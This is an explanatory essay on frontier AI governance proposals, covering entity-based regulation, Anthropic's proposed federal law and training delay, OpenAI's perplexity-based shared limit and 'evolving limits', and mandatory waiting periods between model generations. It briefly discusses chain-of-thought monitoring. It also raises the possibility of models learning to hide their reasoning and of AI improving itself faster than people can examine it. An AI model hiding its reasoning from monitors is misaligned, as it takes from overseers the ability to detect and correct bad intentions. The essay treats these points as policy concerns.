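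*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models, so that the law lasts longer. A model's dangers increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, so a legal test based on the model's own traits soon goes out of date. A company stays recognisable while its products change, which is why American law already regulates insurers and financial firms this way.

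Anthropic's proposed legislation of June 2026 combines both approaches. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could block or withdraw dangerous models, and officials would review the criteria at least once a year. A small newcomer with a powerful model would not be covered, but large companies could not cite its looser limits as a reason to go below the legal minimum.

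Companies can also satisfy a law with a separate document, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keep any stricter commitments outside it. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California alongside its own policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that Anthropic will write one version for the law and another "for real". The law then holds the company to the minimum, but the company can still loosen the stricter version.

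### Perplexity as a shared limit

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. In September he had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

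The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models predict one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token in a test, the model gives some probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N*.

A lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the correct token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 per cent. A model at about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He has not proposed that range as the limit.

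Developers can measure perplexity before they know what a model can do, and it has stayed informative while many benchmarks have saturated. Pachocki argues that new abilities emerge mainly from improvements in perplexity, so a limit on it might cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

The weaknesses he lists himself are serious, though. Perplexity reflects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It misses later improvements, such as training a model to reason step by step. According to thezvi, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, without reaching it. OpenAI's scores began to improve again only with GPT-5.3.

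Scores are also hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and averages 0.80, while another splits it into 200 tokens and averages 1.00. Both total 200, so they predict the file equally well, but the first appears much better. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested dividing the total by the number of bytes to avoid this, though developers would still need a shared test set. Microsoft could compare its new model directly with OpenAI's, at 0.819, only because it had access to OpenAI's data and used the same tokens.

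Perplexity would also mislead reviewers who judged a model by the size of its latest improvement. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what remained. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If that is right, these reviewers would become less worried as the gains became more important.

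### "Evolving limits"

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed limits on how intelligent AI becomes compared with people. They proposed that the limits evolve, and that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal has no number for the first limit, no one to check that companies comply and no penalty for breaking it. Nobody could use it to judge a company's conduct, so it is not yet an agreed limit. Altman has linked the idea to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. But according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*,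 President Trump called that accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

Another concern is that OpenAI's text describes only how the limits would loosen. They would change as confidence in safety methods increases and as human abilities grow, both of which are reasons to loosen them. The text does not describe what would happen if confidence fell, for example because models had learned to hide their reasoning. OpenAI may well intend the limits to tighten in that case, but there would be no written provision for this unless a later version added one.

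### Anthropic's delay and its proposed law

Also on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

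Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. But the blog accepts that the company probably did postpone something. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Its existing products still came out on schedule.

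Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough. The federal law he proposes would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and to accept embedded evaluators. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that an agency could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. States could pass stricter laws, and a careless company could still be sued even if it obeyed the federal law.

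This would supply much of what OpenAI's proposal lacks, but critics see problems. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* mentions the worry that tighter rules could restrict competition and let established companies shape the standards. Another critic, thezvi, argues that companies already test their models and write risk reports, so a law that requires more of both needs some way to give the results consequences. The political prospects are also poor. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Trump rejected it, and China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold China back (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

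Amodei's most novel proposal is a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a better one, and the agency could extend the wait. The aim is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can examine each new version. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial of a 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the model for safety and security research.

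Even if a model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. A waiting period is also easier to check than a capability threshold, because an evaluator with access to the company's records can count the days without judging how dangerous the model is.

A company could avoid the waiting period indefinitely by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and claiming that none of them was significantly more capable. The tenth model might still be far more capable than the first. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a full waiting period.
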